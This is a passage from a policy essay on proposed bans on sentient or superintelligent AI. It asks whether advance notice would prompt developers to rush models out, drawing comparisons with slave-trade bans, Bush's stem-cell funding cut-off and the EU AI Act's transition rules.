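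Metzinger's proposal has an end date but no grace period. Developers would still get notice, because governments would need years to negotiate a worldwide ban. British slave traders had similar warning while Parliament debated ending the trade.

The strictest bill of 2026 would restrict AI based on what it can do, not on whether it might be sentient. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban AI in the United States that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written rules for it. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, but that the bill has little chance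 of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, but the government answered that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much smarter than people AI can get, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

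A limit on capability might stop developers from building some sentient systems but could still allow others. Metzinger points out that intelligence and consciousness need not go together, so a fairly unintelligent machine might suffer intensely.

Some American state bills would declare AI nonsentient by law. Berg and Rosenblatt (2026), in *If AI Becomes Conscious, We Need to Know*, criticise an Ohio bill that would define all AI systems as "nonsentient entities", with no test and no way to revisit the judgment. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would make a similar declaration for all purposes of state law. Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*, reports that a Missouri Senate committee heard a related bill in March 2026. These bills deal with issues such as marriage, property and liability. If a state passed one and later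 banned sentient AI, the ban would not apply to any system, because the state's law would already define all AI as nonsentient.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has come close to calling for a limit. Twin Cities News Talk's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development* (2026) summarises a post in which Suleyman argued that developers have no right to create a new species of conscious beings, because the eight billion people on Earth have not agreed to the experiment. Two months earlier, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for the company's own models. Such a code binds only the company that adopts it, and the company can change it.

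Surveys suggest that most Americans would support a ban on sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that 66 per cent of a representative sample of 1,099 adults supported one in late 2024, up from 62 per cent in 2023 and 58 per cent in 2021. These figures include people who only "somewhat agree" and exclude those with no opinion, so firm support is probably lower. Support was 57 per cent in a second sample of 1,510 people from Prolific, an online research platform, who had more experience with AI and saw less risk in it.

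In the representative sample, 17 per cent believed that sentient AI already existed. The public generally expects it within two to five years. If that forecast is right, a ban announced ten years ahead, as Denmark-Norway's was, would take effect too late to stop the first sentient systems.

### Why nobody can test for sentience

To enforce a ban, officials would need to recognise sentient AI. Scientists know of suffering only in living things. They can infer that other people and many animals suffer from similarities between their brains, but a computer program has no brain to compare. Metzinger adds that the research needed to solve this problem might produce the first machine that suffers.

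A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence of whether it has any, because developers train it to speak in particular ways. Suleyman (2026) makes this argument against Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain and the question as "live enough to warrant caution". Suleyman argues that when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, it is only repeating what its developers taught it.

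Suleyman thinks that AIs do not feel or suffer, and that consciousness very likely depends on being alive, since it probably evolved to help organisms survive. Anthropic takes the possibility that AIs may feel or suffer seriously enough to employ a team on the welfare of its models. No other leading developer had such a team in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

Suleyman's point about training also applies to a model that denies having feelings. If developers trained it to deny them, its denial isn't evidence either. The biological argument doesn't have this weakness, but Suleyman accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

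People who worry about AI welfare disagree with Suleyman more about today's AI than about a future limit. Both could support the same ban on sentient AI, but for different reasons. People who worry about AI welfare may want to prevent the creation of beings that could suffer, while Suleyman fears that conscious AI would compete with humans and be impossible to control.

### What a rush would consist of

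A developer trains an AI model by running huge amounts of data through computer chips, usually for weeks or months, and adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The finished model is a file containing those numbers. A company can then load the file onto chips and run many copies of the model at once.

In a rush, developers could therefore train or release models sooner, buy chips early or make many copies. For each of these, the earlier cases suggest asking whether acting early would avoid the limit and whether developers could act in time.

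| Form of rush | Would it escape the limit? | How quickly could it happen? | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training sooner | Yes, if the law exempts finished models | Months, with chips already owned | Last voyages to Charleston |
| Releasing sooner | Only if the law exempts released models | Days or weeks, by cutting tests | Ditches dug in wetlands |
| Buying chips | Not by itself, but chips are needed to run exempt models | As fast as manufacturers can deliver | Chinese orders for the H20 |
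| Making copies | Only if the law exempts existing copies | Minutes for each file | None |

Copying a model before the deadline would be pointless if the law banned only training, since the owner of an exempt model could copy it at any time. It would make sense only if the law counted the copies that existed on a certain day. Even then, the number of copies running, and how long they ran, would be a better measure of harm than the number of files, because a stored file presumably feels nothing until somebody runs it.

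It is also hard to say what developers would have done without an announcement. Historians of the slave trade can compare imports before a ban with those of earlier years, but AI development changes so quickly that last year's pace is a poor baseline. A company that finished a model just before a deadline might also have finished it then anyway.

### One model, any number of copies

Slave traders had to seize or buy each captive in Africa and carry that person across the Atlantic. Each extra voyage before the deadline added a limited number of enslaved people, and an effective ban stopped any more from arriving.

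A ban on training new sentient models would not limit the number of copies made of existing ones. A developer that finished a sentient model before the ban took effect could keep copying it for as long as it had chips to run the copies. The nearest parallel in slavery is the birth of children to enslaved mothers, but a child took years to grow up, while a company can copy a model in minutes.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law bans the training of sentient AI but exempts finished models. One company completes a sentient model a month before the deadline. It has enough chips to run 100,000 copies at once, and its supply of chips grows by half each year. One copy running for a year is one copy-year, a rough measure of how much experience the model's copies could have. The table gives the total copy-years from the model's completion until five years after the deadline.

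| What the law limits | Total copy-years |
|---|---|
| Training only | about 1,327,000 |
| Training, and running more than 100,000 copies at once | about 508,000 |
| Training, and running any copies after the deadline | about 8,000 |

If the company had missed the deadline and nobody else had finished a sentient model, all three totals would be zero. A single month therefore changes the total by more than a million copy-years if the law bans training alone, but by only about 8,000 if it also bans running the model.

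The total number of sentient copies depends most on whether any company finishes a sentient model before the limit takes effect, and much less on how many companies do. A second company with its own sentient model would add copies only if it brought more chips or more customers. Even a small rush could therefore have a large effect if it led one company to finish in time.

Suppose five companies each have a 10 per cent chance of finishing a sentient model before the deadline at their normal pace. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. If the deadline makes them hurry and doubles each company's chance to 20 per cent, that chance rises to 67 per cent. Assuming that any success leads to the total in the table's first row, the expected number of copy-years rises from about 543,000 to about 892,000.

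Without a ban, some company would presumably have finished such a model soon after the deadline, and the total would have been close to the full 1.3 million. On these figures, a ban with a rush still prevents about a third of the copy-years, while a ban without notice would have prevented all of them. The rush makes the ban less effective, but the ban would be worse than no ban only if the deadline led someone to build a sentient system that nobody would otherwise have built.

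The calculation treats the five companies' chances of success as independent, but they use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together, which would lower the chance that at least one succeeds. It also assumes, more plausibly, that one model could supply the whole market. Suleyman describes an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, worked together on one goal.

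### Why developers might hurry

The forum essay warns that a ban might drive companies to work in secret, leave the work to the least ethical developers, and go unenforced in some countries. It doesn't mention a possible rush before the ban begins, but the history of other limits gives some reason to expect one.

An exempt model could become more valuable if the law stopped rivals from building anything comparable. Slaveholders expected a similar gain from a trade ban, but each planter could sell only the people he held, so he could profit from the scarcity of labour even if many others had also bought more people before the ban. The owner of an exempt model could run copies for any number of customers. If five companies beat the deadline with similar models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running the copies. A company would therefore have the most reason to hurry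 if it expected its rivals to miss the deadline.

Fear of being left out may be a stronger motive. A company that missed the deadline might have to compete for years with an older model against rivals whose better models were exempt. Havana's slave merchants made a similar complaint about their competitors in Brazil. Even a developer that didn't want to create sentience might feel this fear, because nobody can test for sentience and the company couldn't be sure that its next model would fall outside the law.

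Developers could also respond faster than slave merchants, who had to wait months for each voyage. An AI company already has chips and could move some from serving customers or running experiments to finishing a large model early.

Releasing a model early would be even easier, since the company could just shorten its tests, much as landowners in North Carolina could just dig ditches. The tests it cut might include any that looked for signs of suffering.

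A rush would probably come late in a long grace period, because AI models lose value quickly. Suppose a model loses half its value each year and money earns 10 per cent a year elsewhere. If the owner earned nothing from the model while holding it, prices would have to rise to 2.2 times the starting level to justify holding it for one year, and to more than 4.8 times for two. A company that sold the model's services while it waited would need a smaller rise. But models lose value mainly because better ones replace them, so a limit that kept better ones from appearing would slow the loss, as export controls did for older chips in China.

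### Why they might not

AI companies already compete to finish the next model first, so they may not be able to speed up much before a deadline. Companies that already use every chip they can get would be like the coal plants that were running near full capacity.

This argument applies better to total output than to the choice of what to build, because a company with no spare capacity can still move chips from one project to another. It also hardly applies to early release, where the main obstacle is the company's own caution. Altman and Brockman's proposal for agreed limits suggests that some companies might accept a slower pace if their rivals did too. But an agreement that took effect in a year would give none of them a reason to slow down before then.

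The difference in what buyers want is more important. Planters wanted the forced labour of enslaved people, and trade bans cut off its supply. A business that uses AI to write software wants working software and doesn't need the system to feel anything. If developers can provide the same abilities without sentience, an exempt sentient model is worth no more than any other, and nobody gains by hurrying to build one before the limit takes effect. A company selling artificial companions might want its product to seem to have feelings, but a convincing imitation would be enough.

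Metzinger describes how suffering could become profitable. A system that suffered when it failed, and couldn't switch the suffering off, might have a strong motive to learn across many kinds of task. If it learned faster as a result, companies would have a commercial reason to create suffering. This is only a possibility, but if it happened, the market for sentient AI would be much more like the market for slaves, because the harm would be part of what made the product useful.

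Some people do want to create sentience for its own sake. The forum essay distinguishes large companies, which might create it by accident, from researchers who are trying to create it, and reports that some leading consciousness researchers think success would be "monumentally cool". A ban would forbid what these researchers want to do, so they would have the clearest reason to hurry. They may have far fewer chips than the large companies, but one success could be enough if others copied the model.

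Developers would find it hard to anticipate a vague law. North Carolina's forest owners knew which bird the law protected, and Chinese companies knew which chips the United States was likely to restrict. But a developer warned of a limit on sentient AI would not know whether it covered the model in training, the one after that, or no model at all.

Some companies might respond to this uncertainty by ignoring the law, as many Danish planters did. Others might assume that the law could cover any advanced model and try to finish as much work as possible before it took effect. A vague law could therefore cause a wider rush than a clear one, if companies took the threat seriously. They have little reason to now, since even the bills against superintelligence are unlikely to pass soon.

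Advance notice could also lead developers to avoid building sentient AI, much as it led coal plants to buy cleaner coal early. Metzinger thinks a system must meet four conditions to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself. If he is right, removing any one of the four would prevent suffering, and engineers could use a grace period to learn how.

However, nobody could check whether developers had succeeded in making an AI non-sentient. Regulators can measure sulphur dioxide in a chimney, so a power plant has to cut its emissions to comply. A developer might satisfy a test for sentience by removing only the outward signs. In 2025, Suleyman urged developers to build useful AI while "minimizing markers of consciousness", such as claims to have feelings (quoted in Willison, 2025). This might keep users from becoming attached to a machine, but it would not change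 whether the machine felt anything.

A ban might also discourage companies from finding out whether their systems are sentient. Suleyman wants any evidence of AI consciousness made public immediately, but according to the forum essay, a company facing penalties would be reluctant to admit that it might have created a sentient system. Metzinger's ban covers research that "knowingly" risks creating consciousness, so a developer might be legally safer if it never investigated the risk.

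Whether companies would rush therefore depends largely on how lawmakers define the limit. If lawmakers banned sentience itself without a way to detect it, most companies would have little idea which projects to hurry, and a large rush would be unlikely. To make the rule enforceable, lawmakers might instead limit something measurable, such as a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. Developers could easily tell which projects such a rule would stop, and those would include the products their customers pay most for. Companies would therefore have more reason to act before a limit began if it was easier to enforce.

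### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Enslaved Africans were people, and no one honestly doubted it. Even the clause that protected the American slave trade referred to them as "such Persons". Traders took them from their families and communities, and many fought back or escaped. An AI system has no earlier life to be taken from, and it may have no experiences at all.

When a ban kept a slave ship from sailing, the people it would have carried still existed and some of them stayed free, but when a ban keeps a developer from building a sentient system, nobody exists who benefits from it. The forum essay therefore counts the happy beings who would never live as a possible drawback, though philosophers disagree about whether this is a loss. Ending the slave trade had no such drawback. One can at least imagine a sentient AI that is glad to exist and that nobody mistreats, but the slave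 trade could not have been carried on without harm.

Comparing enslaved people with computer programs can also be offensive. Slaveholders valued human beings as equipment, and the comparison can seem to repeat this. It can also suggest that the humanity of Africans was once an open scientific question, as machine sentience is now. People who denied that Africans were human had plain evidence that they were, and a financial interest in ignoring it.

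The comparison is easier to defend when it covers only how the merchants, planters and companies that stood to profit behaved when they expected a law to stop them. Even then it is incomplete, because enslaved people helped shape the laws, most clearly through the revolt in Saint-Domingue. A forecast about AI companies has no similar factor to consider unless AI systems come to influence the limits placed on them.

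## How the terms of a limit change the incentive to rush

A company that hurries to finish an AI model before a limit takes effect is betting that the law will exempt the model and that the exemption will be worth more than the cost of hurrying. The terms lawmakers choose affect both the chance of an exemption and its value.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an exempt model would earn a company an extra $1 billion, that the company thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of getting the exemption, and that rushing costs $200 million. The expected net gain from rushing is then $400 million. The table shows how other terms of the limit could change that gain.

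| Terms of the limit | What changes | Expected gain from hurrying |
|---|---|---|
| Everything finished by the effective date is exempt | – | $400 million |
| Immediate effect | The company must act before the announcement, with a 20 per cent chance of guessing right | 0 |
| Cut-off date before the announcement | Only a 10 per cent chance that lawmakers relent and move the date | −$100 million |
| Charge of $300 million per model during the grace period | Hurrying costs more | $100 million |
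| Only existing developers may continue | Fewer rivals, so an exempt model earns an extra $1.5 billion | $700 million |
| No lasting exemption | Existing models must stop soon after the deadline, so the extra profit falls to $200 million | −$80 million |

Governments can also add to the gain, as Denmark-Norway did by lending planters money to buy people.

### Immediate effect and early cut-off dates

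A limit that takes effect the day it is announced leaves no grace period, but legislatures debate in public, so companies can still hurry while a bill is pending. An immediate limit burdens people whose projects were legal the day before, so they have good reason to fight it. It also gives officials no time to prepare. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to a 2023 call for a six-month pause, warned that no US agency had clear authority to order one and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

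Lawmakers can give notice of a limit without rewarding a rush if they set the cut-off date before the announcement. The British act of 1806 did this for newly contracted slave ships. The hardest cases are projects already under way. A developer who was halfway through training a model on the cut-off date would lose the investment, so lawmakers would probably face demands to exempt unfinished work. If they agreed, companies could claim that almost any project had begun before the cut-off.

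### Bush's stem-cell decision

Extracting embryonic stem cells destroys the embryo, which is only a few days old. The cells can keep dividing in a laboratory, so one embryo can produce a "line" that supplies researchers indefinitely. Congress banned federal funding for research on embryos in 1995. President Clinton's administration decided it could still fund stem cell studies if it did not pay for the extraction, as America Magazine explains. Under that rule, according to Christianity Today's *Stem Cells*, someone else could destroy the embryo and pass the cells to a researcher with a federal grant. The prospect of grants therefore gave private laboratories a reason to make new lines.

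On 9 August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to the 60 or more lines that already existed. In his address (Bush 2001, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*), he described these as lines "where the life and death decision has already been made". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) said that public money should not "sanction or encourage" the destruction of more embryos. After the speech, nobody who made a new line could expect federally funded researchers to use it.

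The public had less than a day's notice of Bush's speech on stem cell funding. According to McClellan (2001), in *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan*, the White House asked the television networks for airtime that morning, and Bush spoke at 8 p.m. Texas time. Laboratories had known since January that Bush was reviewing the policy, so they could have hurried to make stem cell lines before he decided. But they could not know whether he would fund all lines, existing lines or none, so they had little reason to rush.

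The decision restricted only funding, so private laboratories could still legally make new lines. A government could similarly refuse to fund or buy sentient AI completed after a certain date. That would do little to restrain companies that rely on private investors and customers.

A cut-off date removes the reward for acting after that date only if people expect later governments to keep it. President Obama opened federal funding to newer embryonic stem cell lines in 2009, so some laboratories that had made lines after Bush's cut-off date benefited after all.

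The reason for exempting existing stem-cell lines is that using them destroys no further embryos. This reason applies poorly to sentient AI, because a sentient model could suffer every time somebody ran it.

### Charges, caps and limits on who may act

A charge during the grace period has to be large to stop a rush. In the earlier invented example, a planter faced a price of 300 for each person bought and saw an 80 per cent chance of enforcement. A charge of 10 would have removed the gain from buying early only for purchases made more than twelve years before the ban. A charge of 50 would still have left a gain in the last four years, and by the final year the charge would have needed to be 98 to remove it.

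The charge therefore needs to rise as the deadline approaches. If it stays below the gain from rushing, each scheduled increase creates another, smaller deadline to beat, as Castlereagh's proposed duty on captives might have done. Companies may accept a charge more readily than a ban because it lets them continue, but the richest can pay it and carry on.

A cap limits quantity directly. Lawmakers could, for example, cap the computing power each company may use for large models during the grace period. They would have to base the cap on use before the announcement, as the American coal programme did with its permits, so that companies could not earn a bigger allowance by expanding. A cap would still be weak protection against sentient AI, because one finished model can be copied any number of times.

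Allowing only existing developers to continue has the same weakness. It keeps newcomers out, but established companies are the most likely to finish a sentient model in time, and they would gain more from doing so because they would face fewer rivals. That advantage makes the law less fair to everyone else, but it might also lead the established companies to support the law, which would make it easier to pass.

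### The EU AI Act's transition rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 mainly imposes duties such as testing and documentation, but it also bans a few practices outright. It treats products already on the market in several ways. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed some of the Act's deadlines. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties were due to begin. The table gives the current dates. The date for existing general-purpose models comes from the text of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

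| Rule | Applies to new products from | Products already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
| Duties for high-risk systems under product-safety laws, such as those for toys | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Exempt unless their design changes significantly |
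| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Had to comply by 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | No exemption |

High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

For general-purpose models, the exemption is only a delay. A company that released a model just before 2 August 2025 gained two extra years to comply, but the European Commission could not fully enforce the duties until August 2026. *What a grace period for AI companies means* (Bertuzzi 2025) reports that the Commission also promised leniency to companies that signed a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the deadline, which suggests that the delay mattered little to at least one leading developer.

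High-risk systems have a much stronger exemption. If a company lawfully sells even one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change. If lawmakers copied this rule for sentient AI, releasing a model once before the deadline would allow a company to make unlimited copies of it afterwards.

Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act* calls the exemption a loophole and notes that product-safety laws usually set a later date by which existing products must comply or leave the market. The Act's official reasons for the exemption are legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for users. The law firm finds these reasons unconvincing because the same Act sets a final date for general-purpose models.

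The amendments widened the loophole. The original Act exempted high-risk systems on the market by 2 August 2026. The new text exempts those on the market by the date the duties begin, so postponing the duties for hiring software also gave companies 16 more months to qualify. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, warned that the delay would let more systems escape the duties as "legacy" products. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties without moving the cut-off date.

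In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, said the timetable gave companies an incentive to release the riskiest systems early, because the law places the most duties on them. The campaigner Bram Vranken made a similar prediction. Neither named a company that had moved a release forward, but they spoke 20 months before the new deadline for hiring software, and any rush would more likely come in 2027. It may also be small, since companies that sell early would save only the cost of compliance and would lose the exemption if they significantly redesigned their product.

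How much a developer may change an exempt product therefore matters. Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) argued that every modified version of an exempt general-purpose model should also be exempt, partly because it would be absurd for a small adjustment to trigger duties that the original escaped. Under a limit on sentient AI, such a rule could let a developer finish a basic model before the deadline and make it sentient afterwards.

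### Training, release, copying or running

A limit on sentient AI could apply to training, release, copying or running. A limit on training is comparatively practical because large training runs need many chips for weeks or months. But if it exempts models that have already been trained, it gives companies the strongest reason to rush.

The EU's ban on AI for making intimate images without consent covers the sale and use of such systems but lets companies develop the technical ability to make images. This makes sense when the harm comes from what people do with the product. For sentient AI, a ban on release alone would let a company keep a suffering system running in its own data centre.

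Copying is hard to police because it takes minutes and leaves the original unchanged. A limit on running models would address the harm more directly and remove most of the profit from finishing them before the limit took effect. Enforcing it would be a much larger task, because officials would have to monitor data centres for as long as the limit lasted and would still need to know which models it covered.

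### Why a computing-power threshold could miss sentient AI

Lawmakers who cannot test for sentience might limit computing power instead, by banning any model whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A common threshold is 10^26. But according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year used fewer operations than that, including some that set performance records. A ban above 10^26 would therefore have allowed some of the world's most capable models.

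Developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as the threshold for regulating large developers. A lower threshold would cover more models now but would become outdated in the same way.

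Regulators have also focused mostly on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) found that nearly every major AI regulation, in force or in draft, was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the main source of new abilities. But much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities.

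The gap would remain even if lawmakers counted the computing power used in both stages. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figures for Claude already include the later training.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. This might make the problem worse if Metzinger is right that suffering could help a system learn, because reinforcement learning depends on the difference between success and failure. Nobody knows whether reinforcement learning involves any experience.

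Even a perfect measure of ability would not measure sentience. A computing threshold would also give developers a reason to finish models above it before the limit began and to build ones just below it afterwards.

### Systems that already exist

Stopping an existing sentient system might itself be wrong if its experiences are mostly good, because deleting it might take away a future it would have enjoyed. If the system mostly suffers, the harm comes from running it. Officials who could not tell whether a system was sentient would be even less able to tell how well its life was going.

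A law could instead require companies to stop running a model but keep the file. Companies could then run it again if scientists found that it had good experiences. But this might not help the beings concerned. If each running copy is a separate individual, restarting the model would create new individuals, not bring back those that had stopped. Companies already start and stop copies constantly, so on this view a ban on running the model would mainly prevent new individuals from coming into existence.

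Exemptions under the slave-trade bans protected the owners' property and did nothing for the people they held. A limit on sentient AI could protect existing systems without protecting their owners' profits, for example by letting copies already running continue but forbidding the company to sell their work or make more copies. Finishing a sentient model early would then cost the company money rather than earn it a profit.

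However, companies expecting that cost might rush to delete possibly sentient systems before the law took effect, instead of rushing to create them. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to ban deletion from the day they announced the plan. They would also need to watch for companies that avoided the cost by denying that their systems were sentient.

### The case for giving notice

Immediate bans are often politically impossible. Slaveholders might have blocked both the Danish ban and Congress's power to pass an American one if either had taken effect at once. But delaying a ban did not always win enough support to pass it. The House of Lords never ratified the British ban planned for 1796.

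A country that limited sentient AI on its own might only drive developers elsewhere. Companies also need time to learn what the rules require and change their plans. In comments published by the Council of the European Union, Finland argued that businesses and public bodies must have "sufficient advance notice" of their duties under the AI Act.

Scientists could use a grace period to develop tests for sentience, but time alone may not be enough. The EU allowed two years to prepare for its main rules on high-risk AI, then postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Scientists are much further from agreeing on a test for sentience than engineers are from agreeing on standards for hiring software.

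A notice period also gives opponents time to ask for a longer one. Business leaders quoted by Pinsent Masons asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the AI Act before key duties began, and the EU later granted delays of 12 to 16 months for high-risk systems. Denmark-Norway refused similar appeals from its planters.

Lawmakers can give notice without exempting whatever people build in the meantime. They could announce a limit that begins in three years but exempts only systems that existed on the day of the announcement. If they had to compensate companies to win their support, they could base payments on investments made before that day, so that rushing would not increase the payments.

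A limit could also depend on a condition instead of a date. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that each company promise not to cross certain limits until it can understand and monitor its AI well enough. A similar rule for sentient AI could take effect immediately and end when scientists had a reliable test for sentience. Developers would have a reason to pay for research on such tests, though they would prefer tests that their own systems could pass.
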